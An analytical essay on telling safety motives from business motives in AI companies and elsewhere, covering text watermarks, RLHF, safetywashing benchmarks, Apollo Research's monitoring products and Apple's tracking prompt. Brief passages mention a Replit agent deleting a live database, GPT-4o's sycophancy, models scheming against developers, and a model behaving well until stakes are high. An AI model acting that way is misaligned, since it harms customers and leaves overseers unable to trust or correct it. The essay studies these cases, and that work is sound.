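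His list is one supporter's reading of social media, so it can't show how common each motive was. Siegler instead argues that Google had an easier time because fewer people use Gemini for serious writing and because Google presented SynthID mainly as a tool for images, video and audio. Both explanations could be true, and both suggest that the commercial risk depends on the company's customers as well as on the watermark.

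Customers can also avoid watermarks by switching to open models, which they can download and run themselves. A rule that binds every major company wouldn't prevent this. Eleanor Berger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wasn't worried that the watermark would do any harm, but she objected to paying for software that served someone else's purposes. She said that the more this happened, the more she would be "pulled towards using open models". A reader of Aaronson's blog compared an expensive, watermarked American model with a Chinese one that runs on a home computer and leaves no mark.

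### Did customers leave?

Few cancellations are known. Business Insider found dozens of posts on X from people who said they had canceled, and interviewed four of them, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). Some showed proof. Anthropic said it had seen no statistically significant rise in cancellations, according to Kumail Shah's *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* suggests that the cancellations might be "a blip" and notes that some people also cited an unrelated news story about the chief executive's wife as a reason for leaving.

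On August 25, two weeks after the announcement, Mynavi News' *Claude「不可視のウオーターマーク」に利用者反発、解約報告も* (2026) still counted the cancellation posts in the dozens, and Anthropic still denied any effect. The company has an obvious interest in denying it, so its revenue is worth checking.

*Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that the company's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. That rules out a mass departure of customers, but growth elsewhere could have hidden a smaller loss. Quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by only $5.4 billion in the third, which included the announcement, but none of these figures isolates the watermark's effect. The third quarter was already almost six weeks old at the time of the announcement, and Anthropic estimates that price cuts alone took about $600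 million off its revenue between the two quarters.

If a hundred customers cancel the most expensive individual plan, at $200 a month, Anthropic loses $240,000 a year. It would take about 330,000 such cancellations to lose 1 percent of $80 billion. Subscriptions also brought in only 21 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the rest came from businesses and developers who pay by use, and they can reduce their use gradually without posting about it.

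These events are the closest thing to a real trial of OpenAI's survey question, because Claude was about to have a text watermark and ChatGPT was not. A drop in use as large as the survey's more alarming readings would be hard to miss, and there is no sign of one. The comparison is loose because Claude's customers in 2026 differ from ChatGPT's in 2023, and because OpenAI had committed to the same EU code, so people who switched to ChatGPT could expect a watermark there before long. Google's experience is also reassuring. It has marked Gemini's text since 2024, and Sacra puts the Gemini app above a billion monthly users in August 2026, though the app might have grown faster without a watermark.

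So OpenAI may have overestimated the danger. That matters less for judging its motive, which depends on what its leaders believed when they decided.

### What OpenAI's decision implies about its motives

A cynic can accept that OpenAI feared losing sales and find that damning. As the cost-limit claim predicts, the company held back a finished tool that the public wanted by four to one, mainly because customers might leave.

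It is good evidence for that claim, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's interest in safety was fake. In the example with two companies, each one values marking at 2 and expects to lose 6 if it marks alone, so it leaves its text unmarked. A company that values marking at zero would do the same. OpenAI's decision suggests only that it valued the watermark less than the sales it expected to lose. The cynic's case is stronger if the expected loss was small, because OpenAI then gave up a public benefit to avoid a small loss.

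OpenAI's decision not to release the watermark also weakens the revenue claim, at least for this watermark. The company could have used it to trace accounts, catch rivals that copied its model or sell access to the detector. If its leaders had expected these uses to bring in more than the lost customers would cost, they would have had a strong reason to release it. In the reported debate, the wish to keep users was also an argument against release. If the watermark had been meant to make money, the people worried about revenue should have supported it.

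OpenAI's decision to withhold the watermark doesn't rule out that the company built it for profit in 2022 and learned only from the 2023 survey that it would lose money. But no reported document describes such a plan, and Aaronson's stated purpose from the beginning was to expose misuse. The decision also doesn't show whether OpenAI secretly watermarked its text. It could have done so to keep that text out of its training data without upsetting anyone, though there is no evidence that it did.

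Watermarks that expose resellers may also fail to pay for themselves, because a company that bans resellers immediately loses their payments. It comes out ahead only if enough of the resellers' customers then sign up directly, or if the ban keeps a competitor from copying its model. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to Sacra.

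## The case that safety and profit can go together

A company can want both safety and profit, although the revenue claim and the commercial-risk argument are both based on the assumption that the two conflict. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. A safeguard against such accidents protects customers and makes the agent easier to sell, so the people who build the safeguard may never have to decide which reason matters more.

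### What economists expect of a responsible company

Economists call it corporate social responsibility when a company does more for society than the law requires. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), the Stanford economist David Baron distinguished three reasons companies do this: profit, altruism, and threats from activists who can turn the public against them.

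According to *Meeting with David Baron and introducing private politics* (Bastianutti, 2011), Baron called all such conduct "social performance" in his later work and used "responsibility" only for conduct that comes from moral duty. He thought most social performance was a way to increase profit.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offered a related list in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010). A company may do well by doing good, because a longer view of its own profits favors decent behavior. It may act for stakeholders, such as customers or employees, who will give up some money for a cause. Or its managers may spend the owners' money on causes of their own. Together with Baron's activists, this gives four predictions about a safety feature:

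| Why the company acts | Who bears the cost | What happens to the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | Nobody, if the forecast is right | The company keeps it if it prevents larger losses later, such as lawsuits |
| Stakeholders want it | The stakeholders | The company keeps it if they know about it and will pay for it |
| Managers want it | The owners | The company keeps it even at a loss, until the owners object |
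| Activists threaten the company | The company | The company keeps it while the threat lasts |

Investors can be among the stakeholders. Suppose an investor plans to earn $100 from a company and give $10 of it to a cause. She is just as well off if the company pays her $90 and spends $10 on the same cause. Bastianutti describes a 2007 model in which Baron showed that a responsible company needn't lose such investors. That weakens the first premise of the revenue claim, at least for investors who value a company's safety work as much as their own donations.

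Researchers have looked at competition to try to tell whether companies do good for profit or from duty. Companies that do good to stand out from rivals should do more of it in competitive industries, while competition should make no difference to those acting from duty. A 2007 study found that companies in competitive industries did more good works, but in 2009 Baron and colleagues found that competition had no effect after accounting for unmeasured differences between companies.

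A sincere-sounding mission can be a business strategy. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Albuquerque and Cabral, 2022) models shareholders who care only about money but commit their company to a broader mission. The commitment changes how companies in the industry behave and can make the shareholders richer. Under some conditions, the industry becomes a coordination game, in which each company does best by matching the others.

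In the earlier example of two companies that could watermark their text, each valued its own marking at 2, and a company that stopped marking while its rival continued got 106 instead of 101. Suppose the value rises to 8 when both mark, because customers come to expect watermarks. Each company then gets 107 when both mark, so neither wants to stop and get 106. But a company that marks first still gets only 96 until its rival joins, compared with 100 if neither marks. A company that could credibly commit to marking might accept that temporary loss to get its rival to mark too.

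### Safety as a product

Some safety researchers now want to sell what they make. Apollo Research (2026) tests advanced AI models for dangerous behavior, such as scheming against their developers. In January it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Apollo had been a nonprofit project, and it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents.

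Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, explained the reasoning in *The case for AGI safety products*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Hobbhahn uses to mean systems that can run research projects that would take a human expert six months or more.) His argument depends on an overlap between what customers will pay for and what reduces extreme risks. A business will pay for a monitor that catches an agent leaking private data, and much of the same technology could catch an agent deceiving its developer. Likewise, access controls that keep out hackers also limit what a misaligned model can do.

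Hobbhahn thinks the market for AI safety could become huge. He puts computer security at 5 to 10 percent of the IT market and suggests that AI safety might reach a similar share, though he sees reasons it could be much smaller or larger. He accepts that the case fails if today's safety methods won't work on more powerful systems.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a similar argument about AI agents in general. It lists worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to their adoption. Work on confining agents, or on stopping hidden instructions from hijacking them, would therefore make agents safer and help companies sell them.

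Hobbhahn calls the danger "getting pulled sideways". A company starts by selling safety tests to AI developers, who then offer it more money for capability tests or training environments. The founders can always tell themselves that the extra income will pay for more safety work, and Hobbhahn worries about reasoning this way himself.

Apollo tries to guard against this by reserving board seats for independent directors who may put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. But he holds one of three seats, and the plan for a larger board reserves two of six, so these directors can object to a profitable distraction but can't outvote the rest of the board.

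A reader of Hobbhahn's post who was also thinking of building monitors asked whether a company that cared only about money would build the same product, in which case a safety motive would add little. Hobbhahn's post gives the partial answer that founders who worry about extreme risks will start before customers ask. A company that waits for demand will build the monitor after the first expensive accident. The reader also feared that good monitors would make AI development more profitable and so speed it up. A reply on Apollo's behalf granted that monitors would probably make AI more productive, but expected little effect on the most advanced models.

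### Do customers pay for it?

The best recent evidence on what users will pay for concerns privacy, which is easier to describe in a survey than safety. In June 2026, Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical plans. The plans varied in price, in whether people reviewed conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. From the choices, she estimated how much extra a user would pay each month to avoid each practice:

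| Practice | Value of avoiding it, per month |
|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

These are large sums, but the choices cost the participants nothing. More than 80 percent said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou attributes this gap more to ignorance than to indifference, since about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained on their conversations. If Zou is right, it would be even harder to get users to pay for safety features, because most know even less about them.

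The more trusted assistant doesn't necessarily have more users either. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 percent trusted Claude more. But only 7 percent of all users relied mainly on Claude, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT. Claude's users trusted it far more than other people did, which could mean that using it builds trust or that people who already trust it choose it.

Other experiments suggest that privacy can sell. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, found that privacy affected how much people wanted to use a chatbot, but how they interacted with it did not. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), users of personalized AI offered more than theory predicted for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. But no real company can guarantee that, and users might offer much less for a weaker label.

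A public stand can attract customers too. Claude topped the App Store in early 2026 while Anthropic was in a dispute with the US defense department. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) presents this as a sign that the company's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics assumed. But customers had read about that dispute in the news, and they are unlikely to reward a safeguard they have never heard of.

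Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, is a closer test because it is a recognized safety problem. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary version gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Users found a second version, which the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic, less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although this result was statistically weaker.

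So companies have little reason to make chatbots more flattering. But the experiment didn't test a less flattering version, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to what users like best. If so, market pressure will prevent extreme flattery but won't reduce the present amount.

OpenAI learned in April 2025 that customers can both encourage and discourage a model's flaws. It withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. By OpenAI's own account, it had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and the people who tried the new version beforehand seemed to like it. Users had encouraged the flattery when they rated single answers, but then complained about its effect on the product as a whole.

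### How alignment research became a selling point

Training on people's judgments was originally a safety project. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. One model learned to predict their choices, and another trained on those predictions as its reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

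OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues. They began with GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what the user wanted. Contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the language model to score well on it, which produced InstructGPT.

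People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

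The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. But when asked to be toxic, its outputs were more toxic than GPT-3's, because it was better at following instructions. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training.

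Some safety researchers later regretted the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They argued that it made AI more useful and profitable, which brought in money and hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had worked on it because researchers needed to try the simplest approach before they could study its failures. He thought that companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that holding back would have risked a more sudden jump later. But he rejected the idea that any progress in RLHF is progress in alignment.

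Christiano's account of his motive is credible, since there was no popular chatbot to improve in 2017. His claim about the effect is harder to check, because nobody can know what would have happened in 2022 without InstructGPT. He could have been sincere and still have helped to start a commercial race. As with Aaronson's watermark, the researcher who invented the method didn't decide what to do with it as a product.

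### When a safety score measures ability

If a technique improves both safety and usefulness, a company can advertise ordinary progress as safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how easily this could happen by asking whether a model's scores on standard safety tests, called benchmarks, simply follow its general ability.

They first scored 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

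With n models and no ties, that agreement is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90 percent. If one list is the exact reverse of the other, it is −100 percent.

On every benchmark below, a higher score means a safer model:

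| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
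| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including both tests of human preferences, the kind of thing RLHF improves. A company could raise those scores just by training a bigger model. On the last three benchmarks, more capable models tended to do worse, so a company that improved its scores on those benchmarks would be working against the trend.

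One of those trends may not have lasted. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 newer and older models and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. They used a different test, so their result doesn't contradict the 2024 figure, but it suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily more sycophantic. Companies may have worked to reduce sycophancy, whether for their users' sake or to avoid another embarrassment like the one over GPT-4o.

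A high correlation across models also doesn't mean that a particular technique only adds capability. People preferred the small InstructGPT's outputs to those of a model more than a hundred times its size, which greater ability can't explain. Similarly, Ren and colleagues note that one measure of how well a model judges its own uncertainty can be useful for comparing techniques on a single model, even though it mostly tracks accuracy across different models.

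The correlations also can't show why anyone did the work. A researcher who sincerely wants honest AI might spend a year on TruthfulQA and achieve little beyond what a bigger model would have achieved anyway. A company with no interest in public safety might build excellent defenses against jailbreaks because a scandal would frighten its business customers. The first project would look like safetywashing and the second like real safety progress, even though only the first was motivated by concern for safety.

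Ren and colleagues suggest that some companies advertise safety scores for public relations, and that some researchers describe ordinary work as safety to win grants. They also criticize Google DeepMind for reporting a bias benchmark as a safety measure when its creators had meant it only as a comparison. But they call that a mistake, and a correlation isn't enough to tell a mistake from a deliberate pretext without evidence about the decision itself.

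### The safety that customers don't buy

Customers pay mainly for their own protection, which is the most serious problem with relying on the market. Suppose two features each cost a company $1 per customer a month, and each prevents $3 of harm. The first stops an agent from deleting the customer's files, so the customer would pay up to $3 for it. The second stops the customer's chatbot from helping to deceive strangers. A customer who values a dollar of harm to strangers at 10 cents would pay only 30 cents for it. A company that follows demand will build the first feature and skip the second, although both prevent the same amount of harm.

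Hobbhahn accepts part of this. He thinks theoretical safety research and most AI governance work belong in nonprofits or governments, because the pressure to find customers would push them toward something easier to sell. Customer demand could also fail to address extreme risks, because if a model behaves well in everyday use and acts against its developers only when the stakes are high, customers have no reason to complain until it is too late.

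Giving customers what they want can even make other people less safe. Users in Zou's experiment would pay most to avoid human review, which companies can also use to investigate suspected misuse. The survey didn't cover that purpose, and users have good reasons to want privacy. Still, a company that stopped human review might find it harder to catch fraudsters.

The problem is worse for text watermarks, because they mostly benefit people who aren't the company's customers, and many customers would rather not be detectable. In the example above, a customer who would pay 30 cents to protect strangers but $2 to remain undetected values the watermark at minus $1.70, not counting what the company spends on it.

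Some buyers get both the benefits of a watermark and the complaints about it. Claremont Graduate University, for example, planned to watermark the model it runs for its students, whose essays it also has to grade. A newspaper that buys AI tools for its staff might want a watermark for similar reasons. But an individual subscriber usually has no such reason, so a company that depends on individual subscribers can't expect them to pay for a watermark out of self-interest.

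## How to tell a safety motive from a business motive

An AI company might limit how many requests each account can send per hour. The limit slows down a fraudster who wants ten thousand scam messages. It also slows down a rival collecting answers to train its own model, and it saves computing power. The limit has all three effects, whichever of them the company intended.

People within a company may also have different motives. An engineer may have proposed the limit because of the scams, a lawyer may have supported it because of the rival, and the finance department may have agreed because of the savings. Each could explain their own reason honestly, but a reporter who called only one of them would get an incomplete story.

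A company's public explanation is also weak evidence of its motive. Saying "we did this for safety" is easy and sounds better than saying "we did this for revenue", so a company would probably say it whatever the real reason was.

### Two questions to ask instead

"What did they really want?" is therefore a hard question to answer. Two narrower questions are more useful:

1. Would the company have done it without the revenue?
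2. Would the company have done it without the safety benefit?

"Revenue" here includes money the company protects or saves as well as money it earns. Both questions are about what the decision-makers expected at the time, even if they were wrong.

Suppose a safeguard costs 10. The company builds it if the expected revenue plus the amount it would pay for the safety benefit is more than 10.

| Expected revenue | Value the company puts on safety | Without the revenue? | Without the safety benefit? | What made the difference |
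|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | Yes | No | Safety |
| 12 | 6 | No | Yes | Revenue |
| 12 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Either was enough |
| 6 | 6 | No | No | It took both |

In every row, the company builds the same safeguard and can publish the same announcement. If either reason alone was enough, a critic can correctly say the company would have done it for the money anyway, and an employee can correctly say it would have done it for safety anyway. If it took both reasons, critics are wrong to call safety a pretext, but the company would also be wrong to say that money had nothing to do with it. Safeguards that need both reasons may be common, because the people who care most about a harm often need approval from people who manage a budget.

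The best evidence comes from decisions where safety and revenue favor different choices. It also helps to consider each decision separately, because a company can build a tool for safety, shelve it for revenue and later release it because of a law.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Nobody can rerun history without the revenue, so the answers will be probabilities. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another. To update a belief, multiply the odds by that ratio:

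new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Some companies finish a tool and then withhold it, as OpenAI did with its watermark. Suppose companies finished 100 tools built for safety and 100 built for revenue, then withheld 35 of the safety tools and 10 of the revenue tools. (These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has counted.) A safety tool is then 3.5 times as likely to be withheld as a revenue tool. Someone who started at even odds that a tool was built for safety should move to 78 percent after learning that it was withheld, because 35 of the 45 withheld tools were built for safety.

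The ratio should be above 1, because a company usually withholds a tool it built for revenue only if its forecast was wrong.

How far above 1 is a matter of judgment, and so is the starting point:

| Probability of a safety motive beforehand | After evidence with a ratio of 3.5 | After evidence with a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 27% |
| 50% | 78% | 60% |
| 80% | 93% | 86% |

Two people can therefore agree about what the evidence is worth and still disagree about the company.

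If 95 of the 100 safety tools and 95 of the 100 revenue tools came with a press release about protecting the public, the ratio would be 1, and a reader who started at 50 percent would stay there. The fact that a safeguard could make money is nearly as weak as evidence, because most safeguards could, whatever the motive.

If withholding a tool is evidence of a safety motive, releasing it must be evidence against one. In the example, companies release 65 safety tools and 90 revenue tools, so a release lowers the probability of a safety motive from 50 to 42 percent. This evidence concerns only why the company built the tool, not whether withholding a useful tool is admirable.

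A reader can multiply ratios only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Three newspaper reports of the same leaked survey count as one piece of evidence. A reader who counted each report separately, with a ratio of 3.5 each, would reach odds of 43 to 1 and be 98 percent sure, when the survey supports odds of only 3.5 to 1.

### Six tests

Six kinds of evidence are likely to have ratios well away from 1, at least some of the time:

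| Test | What a safety motive predicts | What a business motive predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The company accepts a loss that it doesn't expect to recover | The company acts only when it expects to come out ahead |
| Fit | The design reduces the stated harm about as well as the company knows how | The design does little about the harm and more for the company's income |
| Equal treatment | The company's own products follow the same rule | The rule restricts others and exempts the company |
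| Persistence | The company keeps the feature when it becomes more expensive | The company drops the feature once it stops paying |
| Timing | Work starts when the company learns of the harm | Work starts when a law, a scandal or a rival makes it profitable |
| Documents and testimony | Before the decision, people argued about the harm | Before the decision, people argued about income |

Each of them can also mislead, and cases that regulators have examined outside AI show how.

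### Cost

A *costly signal* is an act that shows intent because an insincere company would find it too expensive. It must also be affordable enough that a sincere company would still do it. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a reputation for safety is worth $30 million to any AI company, and that a sincere company would pay another $20 million for the public benefit. Both kinds of company would build a $10 million safeguard for the reputation, and neither would build a $60 million one. A safeguard shows intent only if it costs between $30 million and $50 million, because then only a sincere company would build it.

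A safety feature's cost suggests a safety motive only if the company expects that cost to be larger than what it will get back. Outsiders rarely see such forecasts, but OpenAI's leaked user survey is valuable because it shows part of one.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner describe four kinds of costly signal in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They apply categories from political science to AI. In that field, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* treats credibility as a problem, one that can lead to war, because people have little reason to believe a statement from someone who would gain by lying.

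A company *ties its hands* when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as never to identify users through a watermark. The promise is only as strong as the chance of getting caught breaking it, which is small unless someone audits the keys.

*Sunk costs* are paid at the start, whatever happens later. If a company spends heavily on a testing laboratory, that is evidence of what it cared about when it paid. But it may care less next year, and it could still release a dangerous model despite having the laboratory.

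*Installment costs* come due over time. If a company pays an independent auditor to inspect its watermark keys every year, outsiders will notice when the audits stop. This makes installment costs the most useful of the four for judging a company over several years.

A company pays *reducible costs* up front but can recover some of the money later. The report's examples include investment in models whose workings people can understand. Such research might prevent disasters, but it might also make the models easier to fix and to sell to banks, so a company that cared only about profit could make the same investment.

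CSET warns that costly signals can be noisy and sometimes confuse their audience. For example, the audience may count losses that fall on someone other than the company sending the signal.

Apple's App Tracking Transparency prompt is a good example. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the app can't read the advertising identifier that lets companies recognize the phone. The change hurt advertising firms. One of them, Criteo, told France's competition regulator that the number of ads it placed in iPhone and iPad apps fell by 61 percent between February and August 2021, while the number on Android rose by 5 percent.

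But Apple generally gets no share of the ad revenue from other companies' apps, while it often takes a commission when users pay for an app, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Criteo's loss is therefore little evidence of what Apple was willing to give up.

Apple may even have gained from the prompt. MediaLaws' *Privacy Protection or Abuse of a Dominant Position?* explains the reasoning of Italy's competition authority that, as advertising became less profitable, apps had more reason to charge their users, which brought Apple more commission, and Apple's own advertising service became more attractive. The evidence for a shift to paid apps is weak, though. PPC Land cites a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, which compared Apple's App Store with Google's and found that the prompt raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront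 price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in 10,000. Upfront prices are only one source of commission, and a small effect doesn't rule out that Apple hoped for a large one. Still, the finding should make critics more cautious about assuming that the prompt earned Apple much extra commission.

### Does the design fit the purpose?

In March 2025, France's competition regulator fined Apple €150 million over the prompt. The regulator objected to the prompt's design but not its aim, and its reasoning in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 25-D-02* (2025) is a detailed example of the fit test.

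Apple argued that existing rules gave people too little control over tracking they barely noticed, and that a short, standard question would give them a free and informed choice. But Apple's prompt had no room for all the information that data protection law requires, so a "yes" didn't count as legal consent. App publishers had to ask again in a second window of their own, which meant that users had to agree twice to allow tracking but only had to refuse once.

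The regulator doubted that a prompt falling short of the legal minimum for consent was necessary to fix a failure of privacy protection. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had called the double request an "unnecessary and artificial complexity". It thought a small change would let Apple use one window for both purposes and keep it just as readable. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, Apple knew of this advice and deliberately chose not to follow it.

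The design had large effects. Publishers reported that 65 to 83 percent of users agreed in the publishers' own consent windows, but only 35 to 47 percent agreed to Apple's prompt in 2022. Apple put the rate for its prompt at 50 to 60 percent. The share of *Daily Mail* users whose advertising identifier was available dropped from 68 to 33 percent soon after the launch.

An extra obstacle to agreeing to tracking works well if Apple wanted as little tracking as possible, but it is a defect if Apple wanted users to make a free and informed choice, as it told the regulator. A company that states its purpose vaguely can make almost any design seem to fit, so the test works best when the company stated its purpose precisely and in advance.

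The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. It found the double request disproportionate because Apple could have protected users equally well by letting developers get consent in a single step. Apple said it "strongly disagrees" and that the regulator had disregarded important privacy protections, according to AppleInsider's *Italy fines Apple 115 million over App Tracking Transparency*. Apple planned to appeal.

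Neither authority had to decide why Apple designed the prompt as it did. Under the French decision's reading of EU law, a dominant company abuses its position with unfair terms if it imposes them on others, they go beyond what is necessary and proportionate for its legitimate aim, and they harm its business partners, consumers or other companies. In principle, the company has to show that its terms are necessary and proportionate. A company could therefore meet all three conditions through clumsy design even if it was sincere, and it would not break the rule if its design was proportionate, even if its motive was cynical.

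The fines are therefore weaker evidence of a pretext than they seem. A bad fit is more likely when a company gains from it, but it can also come from haste or from a designer who hates long legal text. Apple's most telling decision was to decline a small change that the CNIL said would have preserved the protection. Ignorance is thus a poor explanation, though Apple may have disagreed with the advice in good faith.

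Manufacturers have also used safety to defend restrictions on repair, such as gluing parts in place, limiting the supply of spare parts and keeping diagnostic software to themselves. iFixit, a company that campaigns for open repair and sells parts and tools for it, says manufacturers warned of risks to the safety and security of their products. *Nixing the Fix*, a 2021 report to Congress by the US Federal Trade Commission, found "scant evidence" to support the manufacturers' reasons for the restrictions.

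The fit test shows why those warnings need to be specific. A manufacturer might defend a glued-in battery by saying that batteries can catch fire when untrained people remove them. That risk doesn't explain why a trained repairer can't have the diagnostic software, which might help to find a dangerous fault. If the manufacturer's real concern were the stated harm, we would expect it to set stricter rules for batteries than for screens and to make exceptions for trained people.

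The FTC based its findings mainly on public comments and submitted research. "Scant evidence" means that manufacturers hadn't shown that the restrictions were justified. Some may have believed in the risk without ever measuring it. But a company that has restricted repairs for years in the name of safety has had plenty of time to collect accident figures, so the lack of evidence counts against it.

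### Does the company follow its own rule?

A company that believes a practice is harmful should be reluctant to do it itself. Apple did poorly on this test at first. Before it released iOS 15 in September 2021, Apple used iPhone users' data for its own personalized ads without asking for consent, and the CNIL later fined it for this. iOS 15 added a consent prompt for Apple's own ads, but users had to agree only once.

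The wording differed too, according to PPC Land's account of a preliminary assessment by Germany's competition authority. The prompt for other companies' apps used the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol, while Apple's own prompt offered "personalised advertising". The authority concluded that Apple steered people toward refusing other companies' requests and accepting Apple's.

Apple replies that the cases are different because its own ads use data from its own services, and it doesn't combine that data with other companies' data. AppleInsider agrees, and calls the claim that Apple exempted itself a "fallacy" because Apple's apps don't track anyone in the relevant sense.

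The main difficulty with equal treatment is that different rules may be justified if the products carry different risks, and the company usually gets to define the difference. Apple's definition of tracking left out the kind of data that Apple has in abundance. The Autorité de la concurrence wasn't convinced that this data is always less risky. People use Apple's services through a personal account, which identifies them almost with certainty and across several devices. Apple's surveys also didn't show that people worry less when a company targets ads with its own data.

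By Apple's estimate, only about 20 percent of users accepted its own prompt, fewer than accepted the prompt for other apps. The Autorité de la concurrence cited the figure to show that people dislike Apple's data collection too. The figure is also some evidence against the charge that Apple steered people toward its own ads, because its softer wording didn't produce more consent. But the wording may still have been unfair, and even fewer people might have accepted Apple's prompt if it had included a warning hand.

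A company can also pass the test by protecting everyone less. In August 2026, Apple agreed to redesign the prompts in Germany, and the case ended without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple will remove the warning hand and the word "tracking", and publishers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. The head of the German authority said the goal was a free and informed choice, not higher consent rates.

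Reuter (2026) calls the decision absurd in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, an opinion piece for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org. He argues that it weakens a warning that had protected users fairly well, after a campaign that included newspaper publishers. Apple could also have achieved equality by adding the warning hand to its own prompt. Equal treatment is therefore better evidence of a safety motive when a company applies the stricter rule to itself.

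### Does the feature survive when it becomes expensive?

If a company keeps a safeguard after it has become a burden, the original income can't be the only reason for it. Apple kept its prompt after French and Italian fines totaling €248.6 million, and has defended it in court. In January 2026, a Paris judge declined to suspend the prompt in France, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can Still Offer a Key iPhone Privacy Feature in France* (2026).

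That is strong evidence only if the fines were more than the prompt is worth to Apple. The fines came to less than a tenth of a percent of a year's sales, and nobody outside Apple knows how much money the prompt earns or protects. A company that cared only about money would pay the fines to keep a prompt that brings in $200 million a year, but keeping one that brings in nothing would look principled.

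MacRumors also reports that in 2025 Apple warned it might have to stop offering the prompt in the EU because of pressure from regulators. A critic could treat this as evidence that Apple's commitment had limits. The warning could equally have been a bargaining move, since few regulators want to be blamed for removing a popular privacy feature. Or Apple may have believed that the changes regulators wanted would make the prompt useless, although the French regulator said they would not.

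Keeping a safety feature at a loss generally reveals more about a company's motive than dropping one. A company that never cared about safety will drop a feature that stops being profitable, but so may a company that cares about safety only up to a certain cost, as the cost-limit claim predicts. A sincere company will also drop a safeguard that doesn't work. Before drawing strong conclusions from a withdrawal, one should check whether the cost rose or the expected benefit fell.

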